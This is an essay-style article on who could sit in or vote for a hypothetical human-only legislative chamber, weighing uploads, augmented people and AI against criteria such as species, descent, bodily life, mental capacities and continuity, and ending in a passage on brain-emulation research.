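# Who Could Sit in a Human-Only Legislative Chamber: Uploads, Augmented People and Legislators Who Rely on AI

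## What a human-only chamber is meant to protect

A human-only legislative chamber is a hypothetical safeguard for a society in which some voters are software. Only humans could sit in it, and bills would need its consent to become law, so a large population of digital minds could not outvote humanity. A weaker version would reserve some seats for humans in a mixed legislature. No country has such a chamber, and nobody appears to have published a detailed rule for who could sit in one. Anyone drafting that rule would have to draw on the considerable philosophical writing about how humans and digital minds might share political power, and on the example of several legislatures that already reserve seats for particular groups of people.

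A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. Engineers might design one from scratch, as an AI system, or copy one from a brain. A copied mind is called an upload, or brain emulation. To make one, a machine scans a particular person's brain, and software then reproduces its workings. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe whole-brain emulations as computer systems that mirror the causal structure of the brain "to a selected level of detail", which leaves open how much detail is enough. They add that fine-grained emulations of human brains may be decades away, if they ever arrive. An augmented human is a living, born human whose thinking happens partly in implanted or attached devices. A human seat is a seat in a legislature that only a person classed as human may hold.

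### The copying argument

The safeguard responds to the worry that digital minds could outvote humans. Anyone with the hardware can copy a program exactly and quickly. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that a population of digital minds could therefore grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does in several centuries. Each new copy would also start out fully formed, whereas a human pregnancy takes nine months to produce a baby. If every copy counts as a person with a vote, digital minds soon form an enormous majority. Democratic principles would then entitle them to political control, including over welfare payments and the system of property rights.

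Bostrom and Shulman (2023) later argued in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the making of such minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that giving one vote to each instance, meaning each running copy of a mind, would give most power to whoever copied themselves fastest. They also think that digital beings with real moral standing would seem to deserve political representation, so there is a moral reason not to deny them the vote entirely.

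If digital minds can vote, someone who can pay for the hardware to run many copies of one can decide a close election long before human voters become a minority. Suppose a small country has a million human voters, who favour party A over party B by 520,000 to 480,000. One digital mind with the vote prefers B, and its owner doubles the number of running copies every week. After fifteen weeks there are 32,768 copies and A still wins. A week later there are 65,536, which lifts B to 545,536 votes and gives it the election, although the copies make up only about 6 per cent of the electorate. They do not outnumber the humans until week twenty. The example assumes that the copies all keep the same opinions, though real copies might drift apart.

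One remedy is to limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor, societies would quickly restrict the practice, perhaps with a quota of permits or a bond that would-be parents must post. The same reasoning supports limits on digital copying, but that copying happens inside computers, many of them privately owned, and Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor them. The alternative is to change the voting rules, for instance by making copies share a single vote. A human chamber would be another such change, though neither pair of writers proposes one. Its attraction is that it does not depend on an accurate count of copies, because an electorate of humans still splits 52 to 48 however many copies the owner makes.

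How much protection this gives depends on the chamber's powers. A chamber with a full veto can block any bill. Human seats in a mixed house can block a measure only if there are enough of them. Just over a third of the seats would block a constitutional amendment that needs two-thirds, while fewer would give humans little more than a say in debate. Even a full veto can only preserve existing law, and cannot make the other chamber pass a new pension or a larger health budget.

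### Four purposes and one upload

Losing elections is normal in a democracy, so the copying argument needs to explain what humans would lose that a seat could keep for them. There are at least four possible answers. The distinctions between them are inferred from the literature on digital minds, which does not draw them itself. One case shows how they differ. Suppose a woman has voted in the same district for forty years. As she is dying, doctors scan her brain, and she now exists as a single upload, with her memories and political opinions intact.

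A human-only chamber might exist to protect biological needs. Humans need food, medicine and a tolerable climate, while Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to live far more cheaply and to escape pollution, disease and biological ageing. They give the example of a universal basic income. If fast-multiplying digital minds have an equal claim to it, an equal stipend must fall towards what a digital mind needs to keep running, which is less than a human needs to stay alive. A majority could vote for such a stipend without malice. If the chamber exists for this purpose, the upload cannot sit in it, because a failed harvest no longer threatens her, even though she remembers being hungry.

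Preserving the power of existing citizens is instead a reason to admit her. She had a vote before any digital mind did, and she did not forfeit it by falling ill. If the upload is the same person, which Bostrom and Shulman think possible and liken to regaining consciousness after a coma, then barring her takes a vote away from a citizen. This purpose is harder to apply to young people. A child born ten years after the first digital voter is no more an existing citizen than a digital mind switched on the same day. Perhaps children inherit their parents' standing, but then somebody has to explain why copies do not inherit the standing of their originals.

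The seats might instead be meant to give lawmaking a human point of view, that of beings who grow up, depend on one another, age and die. On her first day as software, the upload has that outlook as fully as anyone, but she might not keep it. Shulman and Bostrom think that fast hardware could run a humanlike mind at least thousands of times faster than a brain. At a thousand times the speed, she would experience four thousand years in a four-year term. She would therefore qualify at first, but there would be reason to reassess her later. The chamber's rules would also have to distinguish sharing the human outlook from understanding it, because an AI could qualify if understanding were enough. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) suggest in *Artificial Persons* that an AI trained on the human written record may be better placed to reason about the human standpoint than humans are to reason about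 the AI's.

The aim might instead be to reserve some influence for minds that nobody can copy at will. This aim answers the copying argument most directly and has the least to do with being human. The upload would be excluded because someone could copy her at any time, even if nobody ever has. If the authorities locked her to one machine and could prove it, the objection would fade, as it would for an AI designed from scratch and locked down in the same way.

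The four purposes coincide for everyone now alive, since every voter today eats, is already a citizen, lives a human life and exists only once, so nobody has had to rank them. No legislature had this woman in mind when it wrote its existing definitions of a human being. An eligibility clause that covered uploads would have to rank the purposes, whatever the preamble said about protecting humanity.

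### Who votes and who sits

Control of a human seat depends on voter eligibility (who may elect the holder) and candidate eligibility (who may hold the seat). A rule about candidates alone does not answer the copying argument, which is about who votes, but a drafter could easily stop there because "only humans may sit" sounds complete. Suppose the country with a million human voters admits only humans to its human chamber but lets everyone vote for them, an arrangement known as a joint electorate. The 65,536 copies then vote for party B's human candidates, and B can win that chamber just as it won the other.

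Under the reverse arrangement, only humans vote but they may elect anyone. This prevents copies from counting as voters, but the chamber might still fill with digital minds if human voters come to think that software represents them better. Someone who mainly wants to preserve the power of existing citizens could accept this, because voters can remove the software at the next election. Biological needs may also be fairly safe, because even representatives without such needs would answer to voters who have them. But the arrangement would do nothing for someone who wants a human point of view among the legislators.

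A drafter who cared only about copying might bar the upload from voting for human seats but let her sit in one. The copying argument applies directly to a thousand copies of her with a thousand votes. One copy holding one seat is a much smaller problem, provided that the other copies cannot stand in other districts. This arrangement would be consistent, though it would look odd in a chamber with "human" in its name.

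### Whether humans may claim a privilege at all

Modern democracies have mostly abolished political privileges of birth, and reserving seats for humans would bring one back. Scholars disagree about whether that is defensible, sometimes within a single paper.

Shulman and Bostrom argue for a compromise between humans and "super-beneficiaries", their term for beings that turn resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency. They compare three ways of dividing the world's resources: humans get everything, the super-beneficiaries get everything, or the super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent. Someone who counts only total well-being would find the third option about 99.99 per cent as good as giving humans nothing. An ordinary human might find it 90 per cent or more as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. Since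 nobody can be sure which moral view is right, a deal that satisfies both sides almost completely looks better than a fight. They liken protecting humans to the care that societies already give to minorities that are costly to support, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

That argument is about resources, and votes are harder to divide. A 0.01 per cent share of a 500-seat legislature is a twentieth of one seat. If the bargain supports a human chamber at all, it does so indirectly, because the chamber could help keep the human share safe once humans are few and slow compared with digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom regard protecting that share as the harder problem. One approach they suggest is to create a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement, which is quite different from reserving a chamber for humans. This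 approach has some merit, because a human chamber's veto would work only while the majority kept obeying the constitution.

The same paper warns that before defending a special privilege for humans, people should reflect on the discredited doctrines that once justified the oppression of other humans and the abuse of animals, and should ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. The warning rests on the principles that if two beings function alike and have the same conscious experience, a difference in what they run on or how they came to exist does not change their moral status. A digital mind built very unlike a human one might warrant different treatment because of those differences, but a faithful upload has no such differences. Humans also cannot easily say that they are only favouring their own community, since digital minds who work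 as administrators or advisers may belong to it more than human strangers overseas do.

Equal moral status does not settle who should vote, though. Bostrom and Shulman allow that a state might have overriding practical reasons to limit the political power of copies made through illegal mass replication. The 2020 paper offers a useful test for such limits, which is whether people would accept the same measure for humans in analogous circumstances. A limit on copying probably passes, because any democracy would act against a man who could duplicate himself a thousand times before polling day. A rule that bars a single, never-copied upload just for being software seems much harder to justify.

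In "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published after his death, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that being human is a morally relevant fact and that favouring humans on that basis is not a prejudice like racism or sexism. He thought humans judge from a human point of view because there is no cosmic point of view from which to rank species. According to Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), he thought the only question left in a clash between humanity and powerful aliens would be which side you are on.

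Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams's essay and reports its critics' objections. Julian Savulescu argues that Williams underrates how much favouring humans resembles racism and sexism, relies on a disputed theory that people's reasons depend on what they already care about, and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. A set of university course notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, adds a simpler objection, that someone can deny that humans matter more without claiming a cosmic viewpoint, since that denial is a human judgement too. This objection is hard to answer, but it only puts Williams's critics on an equal footing with him.

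Williams's question about which side someone is on is hard to apply to a human seat because it assumes two clear sides. In an alien attack, it is obvious who the humans are. But the upload voted alongside her neighbours for forty years and could sincerely tell them she was on their side. Augmented people blur the line more gradually. Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) brings Williams into the debate over genetic enhancement, where enthusiasts tend to hold that belonging to the species *Homo sapiens* has no moral relevance.

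Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject both excluding artificial persons and giving them the same rights as humans. They begin with John Rawls's political conception of a person, which requires two capacities: a sense of justice, and the ability to form and pursue a conception of a good life. They argue that neither capacity requires feelings. They do not believe that current AI systems have these capacities, and they expect that only deliberate design would produce them. A system that had them would be a person with valid claims on the state. Requiring sentience in order to exclude it would impose a doctrine on citizens who can reasonably reject it, and would demand proof that humans cannot give of their own sentience. The remaining way to exclude such systems is to replace Rawls's conception with a more metaphysical one. Lazar briefly defended doing so in 2023 but has since changed his mind.

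Extending human rights unchanged to artificial persons fails for a different reason. An artificial person could split into duplicates, merge them again or restore itself from a saved copy. "One person, one vote" presupposes persons whom officials can count, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt there is a clear answer to how many persons such an entity contains. Rawls also assumed people of roughly similar powers, none of whom could dominate the rest. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore tentatively favour recognising artificial persons while rethinking what each kind of person owes the other. They leave open whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitutional order or relate more as separate peoples do, and whether a human could opt in to the other side's constitution. A human chamber would fall somewhere between a shared order and separate peoples, because it would give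 humans a separate voice within one constitution.

Their paper does make the drafting harder, because they hold that examining a would-be citizen's mental abilities before admitting them is profoundly disrespectful. A rule based only on birth or biology could avoid the insult, but Shulman and Bostrom say those differences do not affect moral status. A limit on copying avoids both problems because it need not judge anyone's inner life or rank anyone by origin. Of the four purposes, reserving influence for minds that nobody can copy at will therefore seems the easiest to defend to a digital mind, but it also gives the weakest support to a rule that admits only humans.

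### How likely digital voters are

This protection becomes urgent only if digital minds get the vote. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people for *Futures with Digital Minds*, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers and policy specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. The survey defined a digital mind more narrowly, as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's. Fifty respondents estimated what share of citizens, ten years after the first digital mind appears, will think that digital minds should have civil rights beyond basic protection from harm. Their median estimate was 30 per cent, and only a tenth of them expected a majority. For basic protection from harm, the median was 50 per cent. Individual answers to both questions varied widely.

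Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. The question gave self-ownership as its example of a civil right, so it did not measure support for voting rights. Participants also had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, so their answers are a poor guide to attitudes towards uploads. The public may not be much more sympathetic to uploads. Caviola and Saad cite a survey by Ladak and Caviola that asked people to imagine all relevant experts agreeing that certain very humanlike systems, such as whole-brain emulations, had subjective experience. Most respondents still doubted that the systems would have much of it.

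Since 2022, according to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, a dozen US states have considered bills that would deny legal personhood to AI systems in advance. If that attitude holds, a human chamber will be unnecessary. But the expert survey gives some reason to expect little time to decide once the first digital mind exists. Its median forecast was that digital minds could match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of that point. Creating a human chamber requires only human consent until digital minds can vote, after which it may also require the consent of the voters it would restrain.

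## Criteria for counting someone as human

An eligibility clause could define a human in at least five ways: by species, by birth or descent, by a living human body, by mental capacities, or by continuity with someone already on a register of humans. Almost every voter today meets all five criteria, so election law has had little reason to choose between them. An upload made from a scan of a longtime voter's brain would meet some but not others.

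Political theorists who ask whether AI could ever join an electorate distinguish a species approach, on which only members of one species qualify, from a property approach, on which anyone with the right properties qualifies, such as the ability to understand a law or to suffer under it. The tests of species, descent and body broadly follow the species approach, and the test of mental capacities follows the property approach. The continuity test fits neither, because it depends on who someone used to be.

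Any version of the species approach conflicts with the view that two minds have the same moral status if they differ only in what they run on or how they came to exist. Bostrom and Shulman divide this view into a Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, which covers what a mind runs on, and a Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, which covers how it came to exist.

They allow for exceptions. The philosopher Mary Ann Warren thinks that relationships can raise a being's moral status, so a pet or a human baby gains status from its ties to others. The philosopher Shelly Kagan holds that a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar faculties, because the process that produced that human could easily have produced someone with typical faculties. Neither exception does much to justify keeping the uploaded woman out. Warren's view would favour her because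 she has a family and neighbours, and Kagan's argument might protect even an upload whose mind was damaged by a faulty scan.

A drafter could make more use of Bostrom and Shulman's point that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. Parents, for example, owe their own children more than they owe strangers' children, without thinking the strangers' children matter less. Bostrom and Shulman also accept that a society might have to narrow both principles to reach a settlement most people can tolerate. The principles are mainly meant to stop digital minds from becoming an abused caste, and a digital mind that can vote for one chamber but not the other is far from being in that position.

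### Species membership

Under this rule, every living member of *Homo sapiens* counts as human and nobody else does. Officials could check with a genetic test, although they would normally just assume that the person in front of them qualifies. The upload fails because she has no cells to test.

Federal law in the United States already uses the species name. The *Born-Alive Infants Protection Act of 2002* provides that the words "person", "human being", "child" and "individual" in federal law "shall include every infant member of the species homo sapiens who is born alive". The provision remained in force in the 2024 edition of the U.S. Code, as section 8 of Title 1. The word "include" means that these infants count but does not rule out anyone else, and the section leaves the species undefined. It therefore does not settle whether the upload counts. Her lawyer could argue that she was once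 such an infant and that nothing in the section takes the status away. The other side could answer that Congress was thinking about newborns and never considered what might become of them eighty years later.

The rule fails when someone's genome is only partly human. British law has a test for mixed genomes in section 4A of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which regulates "human admixed embryos". The section lists several kinds, including an embryo made from human sperm and an animal egg, and a human embryo into which a scientist has introduced a sequence of animal DNA, however short. An embryo that mixes human and animal DNA in a way not listed counts as admixed only if the animal DNA is not "predominant".

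This test would be hard to apply to a voter. Section 4A does not explain how to measure predominance, which might mean the larger share of the DNA or the share that does more to shape the body. It defines an animal as "an animal other than man" without defining man. It also applies only to live embryos, which nobody may place in a woman and which researchers may not keep beyond fourteen days of development or the appearance of an early structure called the primitive streak, whichever comes first. Nobody therefore has to use the test to decide whether an adult citizen is human. An upload contains no DNA, so the test does not cover it.

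Parliament expected science to produce cases the list didn't cover, so it let ministers amend the list by regulation. That power makes sense for embryo research, but in an election law it would let a government redefine the electorate that chooses it.

The wording of the 1990 Act had already fallen behind cloning technology. The Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* explains that the Act originally defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Cloning by cell nuclear replacement involves no fertilisation, because scientists put the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed. According to the Select Committee on Science and Technology's *Fifth Report*, Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the Pro-Life Alliance, argued that the Act therefore did not cover cloned embryos. He won in the High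 Court but lost in the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords. In the Lords' decision, *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003), Lord Steyn noted that courts should generally treat Acts as "always speaking", which lets them apply old words to present conditions.

A judge might use the same approach to bring an upload within the word "human". But a cloned embryo is the same kind of organism as any other embryo and differs only in how it was made, whereas an upload also differs in what it is made of. *Quintavalle* is good authority for overlooking how something came to exist, but much weaker authority for overlooking a difference in material.

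A drafter could instead leave "human" undefined and list what does not count. Several American states have done something similar for legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Alexander and Caviola (2026) report that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee had enacted bans on AI personhood by September 2026. Idaho's was the first, enacted in 2022 before the release of ChatGPT. It also covers animals, inanimate objects and environmental entities, and public discussion at the time was mainly about animal rights and environmentalism.

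Bans like these would cover uploads if "artificial intelligence" means any mind that runs on a computer, but not if it means a mind that somebody designed, since nobody designed theirs. Idaho's ban might cover them either way, because a court could treat the computers they run on as inanimate objects. However, these laws do not define a human, and a state law could not settle who may sit in a national chamber. Alexander and Caviola think such broad bans are premature and suggest that a ban on AI voting alone would better address the fear that a company could create huge numbers of voters. Restricting a chamber's seats to humans would be a similarly narrow measure.

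### Human birth or descent

Under one criterion, someone counts as human if they were born to a human or descend from one. The evidence would be a birth certificate, family records or a DNA comparison with relatives. Birth already matters a good deal in the law of persons. According to *MVP* (2025), a preprint that proposes civil rights for conscious AI, Italy and Japan define a natural person indirectly, by starting a person's rights at birth and ending them at death.

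Birth alone is a risky test, because reproduction may change. Under the US Born-Alive Infants Protection Act of 2002, being born alive means leaving the mother's body and then showing a sign of life. A child who developed entirely in an artificial womb would never leave a mother's body. A court could still find that the child is a human being, because the Act says the term shall "include" infants born alive, which doesn't limit it to them. But if a law on who may hold a seat used the same words as a complete definition, it would exclude that person, even with two human parents.

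Defining humans by descent solves that problem but creates another. Suppose scientists wrote a human genome from scratch, built an embryo around it and raised the resulting child. She would be like any other child in her class, but the definition would exclude her because she would have no ancestors.

In *Personhood in the Intelligence Age*, the AI entrepreneur Mostaque (2026) argues at length for origin rather than capacities as the criterion. His argument grew out of a June 2026 Oxford Union debate, in which his side defeated a motion that AI can attain personhood by 173 votes to 128. He separates four kinds of standing: a claim not to suffer cruelty, a claim to care, freedom from ownership, and membership of the political community. In his view, a machine that could suffer might have the first three, but membership, which includes the vote, depends on belonging to the human line.

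Part of his argument is political, and he thinks it works even for readers who reject his metaphysics. Capacities come in degrees, so somebody has to measure them and decide how much is enough. Whoever decides can move the threshold to exclude people they dislike. He considers descent a safer criterion because it does not come in degrees.

A state can make descent a matter of degree, as New Zealand once did. Its Parliament has separate Māori electorates, and until the 1970s the law counted people as Māori for this purpose only if they had at least half Māori ancestry. Parliament then dropped the fraction, and now anyone with a Māori ancestor, however distant, may choose to enrol on either the Māori roll or the general roll. Voters declare their descent themselves. Mostaque could reply that the present rule is the kind he recommends, and it does seem to be an improvement. But it works partly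 because everyone who applies has human parents, and nobody disputes what a parent is.

Whether an upload counts as a descendant would be in dispute. Hubbard (2011), in *Do Androids Dream?*, a law review article on personhood for artificial beings, asks whether the law might treat a digital copy somewhat like the original's child, with a right to demand support. If it did, an uploaded woman would qualify as her own descendant, and so would ten thousand copies of her. The descent rule would then fail to answer the objection about copying, which it was meant to do. A drafter would have to limit descent to biological reproduction or expressly exclude copies. The New Zealand definition does neither, so an uploaded Māori voter would probably have to show that she was still the same person or that a copy can be a descendant.

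In New Zealand, only people of Māori descent can vote in Māori electorates, but since 1967 people who are not Māori have been able to stand in them. A human chamber on this model would require its voters to be of human descent but let them elect a digital mind.

Mostaque would count clones and children with edited genomes as part of the human line, however much laboratory work went into them. He rejects uploads because he thinks there can only ever be one of any given person. An exact copy of a living woman, he says, would be a different person from her, but when an upload is copied, the question of which one is the original has no answer. An upload's defender could reply that her copies are different people too, each with her own life from the moment of copying. Mostaque admits that he cannot refute the view that a being's present capacity for pain should matter more than its origin.

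### A living human body

On this test, someone counts as human if they have a living body made of human cells, which a doctor could check. The American Act of 2002 lists four signs of life in a newborn, any one of which is enough: breathing, a beating heart, pulsation of the umbilical cord, or definite movement of voluntary muscles. If a seat law adapted the list for adults, a patient whose artificial heart produced no pulse could still qualify by breathing. The upload would fail as long as she had no body.

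This criterion suits a chamber that exists to protect biological needs. It also offers some protection against copying. A cloned body would need about nine months to develop and some eighteen years to reach voting age, so nobody could use cloning to enlarge the electorate quickly.

A biological criterion fails when a digital mind controls a cloned body. Suppose a company grows a body from a human cell and installs a computer that directs everything it does. The body eats, sleeps and bleeds, and it would pass genetic and medical tests. Yet the mind that votes might have a backup in another city and lose very little if the body starved. One digital mind could also direct a thousand such bodies and cast a vote through each.

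Requiring that a living human brain control the body would exclude the company's clone, but it would leave the status of augmented people unclear, because their implants do some of the controlling. Hubbard points out that someone with a pacemaker or a cochlear implant, which restores some hearing by stimulating nerve cells, is technically already a cyborg. Few people would bar them from a human seat, so the rule would need a threshold for how much of a person's thinking a device may take over.

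### Mental capacities

A rule based on mental capacities would count someone as human if they can think, understand themselves and act for reasons roughly as a typical person does. Examiners would need evidence from conversation and behaviour, and perhaps from inspecting a brain or a program.

Hubbard's test for artificial beings has three parts. The candidate must be able to deal with its surroundings and think and communicate in complex ways. It must have a sense of itself and care about carrying out a plan for its life. It must also be able to live in a community with others, at least out of mutual self-interest. *MVP* would instead change the legal definition of a natural person to include "any entity capable of consciousness, selfhood, and rational agency". Because many other laws use that term, one amendment would extend civil rights to any AI that qualified.

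A faithful upload passes either test, but so does an AI with humanlike capacities, because Hubbard and *MVP* propose criteria for persons of any kind. Both tests are therefore a poor fit for a human-only chamber, which has to distinguish humans from other persons.

The rule would also exclude some humans, such as a man in a permanent coma, who cannot think or act for reasons. *MVP* deals with this by holding that all humans are biologically "capable" of consciousness, selfhood and agency, even those who have none of them. But the man in the coma is not capable of them now. He qualifies because he belongs to a species whose members usually are, so the rule again depends on species membership.

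It is hard to see how any single capacity could separate humans from animals. A standard high enough to exclude animals also excludes infants and some people with severe intellectual disabilities, while one low enough to include these people also lets in many animals. Functionalist theories hold that a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. *MVP* accepts that regulators who adopted such a theory might find basic consciousness and selfhood in corporations and insect colonies, which could make it illegal to destroy a wasps' nest.

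A drafter would also have to decide which capacities matter. A mind might suffer badly under a law it could not understand, and a legislature ought to consider its interests. Another mind might feel nothing yet analyse the law expertly, and so be able to do much of a legislator's job. A drafter might reasonably want voters to have something at stake and candidates to be able to read a bill, which would require separate eligibility tests.

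Examiners would disagree about the evidence as well. Critics of behavioural tests argue that a machine might only simulate thought and feeling. Hubbard reports the reply that people infer one another's minds from behaviour, so it is arbitrary to refuse to do so for a machine that behaves the same way. Alexander and Caviola describe recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin meant to settle the matter by declaring AI systems non-sentient, and object that a vote cannot resolve a scientific disagreement.

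Mostaque's warning about movable thresholds applies most strongly to *MVP*, which would set up regulatory bodies to assess candidates, grade their capacities and adjust their rights to match. There is good reason to worry about such assessments, since officials in Southern US states used literacy tests for decades to keep Black citizens from voting. Hubbard offers his test only for deciding whether an artificial being should own itself, and leaves open the question of wider political rights.

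### Continuity with a registered human

Under a continuity rule, someone counts as human if they are the same person as someone the state registered as human at birth. A claimant would need an entry in the register and reliable evidence linking them to it. Fingerprints might provide that link for a living person. An upload would need a trustworthy record of the scan, and people would have a motive to forge one.

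This rule suits a chamber that exists to preserve the power of existing citizens, and it gives the uploaded woman her best chance. Whether she qualifies depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Bostrom and Shulman think moving a mind from one computer to another can satisfy its interest in survival, so on their view a change of hardware need not make someone a different person.

Two uploads from one scan break the rule, or at least expose a case it doesn't settle, because the register has one entry and both have an equally good claim to it. The same problem arises if the original woman survives the scan. Officials could recognise whoever applied first, but that would reward only speed. They could reject every copy, but then an enemy could disenfranchise an upload by secretly copying her.

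Another possibility is to give the whole lineage, meaning every copy descended from one original, a single registration. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances of an AI may have collective rights and responsibilities, for example in a shared reputation. Applied to voting, this would give the lineage one vote however many copies were running, which would answer the copying argument without barring the upload. It would be hard on copies who had come to disagree, because they would have to settle among themselves how to use the vote.

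The continuity test needs another test to determine which newborns a clerk should enter in the register. Today the clerk relies on birth to a human mother, so continuity depends on the test of birth or descent. It would also wrongly exclude people whose births nobody recorded, unless they could register later. Although it favors uploads, it does not satisfy the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination. An AI that functioned exactly like the uploaded woman, with the same experiences, would fail the test only because it had a different past.

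### How courts might read the clause

Judges would eventually have to interpret whichever criterion the drafters chose. In *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered whether "woman" in the Equality Act 2010 includes a trans woman with a gender recognition certificate. The dispute arose from Scottish legislation that set a target for the number of women on public boards. The Gender Recognition Act 2004 gives the certificate legal effect "for all purposes", subject to exceptions.

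The court held unanimously that "woman" and "sex" in the Equality Act refer to biological sex. The judges wanted one meaning that worked throughout the Act, and they thought the pregnancy provisions made sense only on the biological reading. They also worried that employers and others could not sensibly apply a category that depended on a confidential certificate. They stressed that they were interpreting a particular statute, and that the Act still protects trans people from discrimination for gender reassignment.

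An upload could meet the same difficulty. Suppose a legislature passed a law that recognised her as the same legal person as before, for all purposes. She might keep her house and pension but still not count as "human" under the law that created the chamber. If that law mentioned members' illnesses and deaths, a court might well conclude that it was written for members with living bodies. Drafters who want to include or exclude uploads would do better to say so in the clause.

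A court can interpret a category, as in *For Women Scotland*, or decide that a state may not use it. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a constitution that reserved the upper chamber and the three-member presidency for Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs. Dervo Sejdić is Roma and Jakob Finci is Jewish, so neither could stand for either body. Candidates declared their own ethnic affiliation, with no test of language, religion or descent. All national legislation needed the upper chamber's consent, which makes the case a fairly close precedent for a human-only chamber with a veto.

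The court found both exclusions discriminatory. It accepted that the need to end a brutal war could explain them, but by 2009 Bosnia had made progress, and there were ways to share power without completely excluding everyone else. If a court ever accepted uploads as holders of human rights, the uploaded woman could bring a similar case. The state would have a better answer than Bosnia had, because the ability to copy software, unlike a war, will not end. It would still have to explain why limiting copying was not enough for someone who had never been copied.

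### The criteria applied to five cases

No single criterion admits the first two people in the table below and clearly excludes the other three, but a rule requiring both a living human body and continuity with a registered human would. Under that rule, the uploaded woman could become eligible again if she gained control of a cloned body and the law accepted her as the same person. The fourth case in the table assumes that the digital mind has no human past.

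| Criterion | Unaugmented person | Heavily augmented person | Upload | Cloned body controlled by a digital mind | AI with humanlike capacities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species membership | Yes | Yes, since implants do not change a genome | No | Yes, if the test looks only at the body | No |
| Human birth or descent | Yes | Yes | Disputed: her original had human parents, but a machine made the copy | The body qualifies and the mind does not | No |
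| Living human body | Yes | Yes, unless the rule limits how much a device may control | No | Yes, unless a human brain must be in control | No |
| Mental capacities | Usually, but not in a permanent coma | Usually | Yes, if the copy is faithful | Yes, if the digital mind has them | Yes |
| Continuity with a registered human | Yes, if someone registered the birth | Yes, on the same condition | Only if the law treats her as the same person | No, although the body's fingerprints might match an entry | No |

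## Whether brain emulations would qualify

An upload's claim to vote for a human seat, or to hold one, depends largely on how much of the original person survives the copying. Nobody can check this yet, because scientists have not faithfully emulated even a fruit fly's brain.

### From a brain to a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of emulating a brain. Researchers first record which neurons fire and when in a living brain, using either implanted electrodes or a microscope that shows active cells lighting up. Mapping comes next and requires a dead brain, which technicians preserve with chemicals and cut into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. They image every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, such as two neurons merged into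 one. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and at how many points.

A connectome does not compute anything by itself. It shows which neurons are connected, but not how strong the signal is at each connection or how learning changes that strength, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Modellers therefore write an equation for each neuron. In a simple version, incoming current builds up in the neuron, with some leaking away, until the neuron reaches a threshold, fires and resets. Modellers use recordings from living brains to help set the numbers in these equations, and hold some recordings back to test the model's predictions. They can also connect the model to a virtual body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

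Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it only needs to match a brain's outputs, and an emulation if it matches them by reproducing what causes them inside the brain. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. An eligibility clause would need this distinction because a chatbot trained on forty years of a politician's speeches will be far cheaper than an upload of her, and her party might prefer it.

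The clause would also have to say how complete a copy must be. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so an upload could lack more than eight billion of them and still meet that standard.

### How far the work has come

Flies have the best-mapped brains. The FlyWire project's 2024 map of an adult female's brain has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the points where neurons connect. AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026) describes a newer map that joins the brain to the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps a male's brain and nerve cord. With more than 166,000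 neurons, it is the largest brain map yet by neuron count, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working model in 2024. As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, they assumed that every neuron had the same threshold and timing, and that the strength of each connection was its synapse count multiplied by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. The model still worked surprisingly well. When they switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. Some of the model's predictions also held when the team tested them on live flies. However, Schons (2026) points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and that the model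 could not learn, fly or socialise.

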